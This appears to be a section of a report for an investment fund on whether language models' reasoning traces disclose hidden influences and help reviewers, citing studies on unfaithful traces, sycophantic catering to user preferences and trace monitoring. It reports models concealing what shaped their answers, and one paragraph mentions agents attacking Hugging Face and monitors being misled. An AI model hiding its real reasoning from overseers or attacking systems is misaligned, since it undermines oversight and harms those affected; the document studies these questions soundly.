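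### Longer traces as explanations

Models trained to reason at length seem to disclose more than models that answer directly. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues much more often. This doesn't show that making a reasoning model write more improves its explanations further.

Gema and colleagues tested the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. When GPT-OSS-120B went from medium to high effort, its traces became about six times as long, and the share of hidden influence fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, and Inkling improved in only one of four conditions, but the traces of these two models lengthened much less, which made them weaker tests. Even for GPT-OSS, the judge may have found more admissions only because it had more text to search.

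Comparisons between models show no consistent benefit from longer reasoning traces. In Young's study, OLMo-3-7B produced the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged 57% of influential hints. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 85% with a median of 951 tokens. In Anthropic's earlier test, unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones. When Huang and colleagues had agents debate, the agents' reasoning scores were highest in the first round and then declined.

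Some of the additional text may have no effect on the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that examined models' internal activity and found that they sometimes settled on an answer early but kept writing. The fund can test for this by stopping the model partway and asking for its verdict. If the verdict after 500 tokens almost always matches the verdict after 4,000, the text in between probably had little effect on it, though that text might still contain a useful warning.

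A longer trace also takes longer to read. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about three minutes for 951 tokens, twelve for 3,818, and more than an hour for the roughly 22,000 that DeepSeek generated per batch of stocks in Chen and Wang's study. A reviewer with five minutes will skim and may miss a misread year, as Citigroup's trader missed the warnings about the basket.

### Whether explanations help the reviewer

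Gema and colleagues tested whether traces help a model review another model's work. The reviewing model scored how likely an answer was to cater to the user's preference. The researchers measured the chance that it scored an answer that catered to the preference higher than one that didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it saw both the answer and the trace. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and it brought no detectable improvement when the preference came through a tool. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker reviewer, the trace added 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition. Both models performed worse where more of the influence was hidden. A fund that relied on traces to catch undisclosed influences would miss many.

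Traces may be more useful for detecting behaviour that plainly breaks the rules. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company itself judged that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the attack if the monitoring had been running. They also warn that biased reasoning in a trace can mislead a monitor even if the model isn't trying to deceive it.

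None of these studies tested human reviewers, so they don't show whether explanations help people catch errors or merely make them more trusting. The two effects would change a reviewer's error rates differently. In a hypothetical example where 80% of proposals are good, a reviewer passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones without explanations, and 97% and 45% with them.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Good approvals | Bad approvals | Precision | Gain at cost ratio 10 |
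|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 720 | 60 | 92.3% | +120 |
| With explanations | 776 | 90 | 89.6% | −124 |

This reviewer would agree with the proposer more often, work faster and probably say the explanations helped. But at a cost ratio of 10, the explanations would turn a profit into a loss. Explanations improve precision only if they raise the pass rate for good proposals by a larger factor than the pass rate for bad ones.

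A fund could test whether explanations make reviewers pass more proposals with factual errors by using proposals it already knows to be right or wrong and showing reviewers the explanations for a random half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of bad proposals that pass, it would need about 160 bad proposals in each half. It should use its own proposer's mistakes and the explanations the proposer wrote for them, because those are what reviewers would face in practice.
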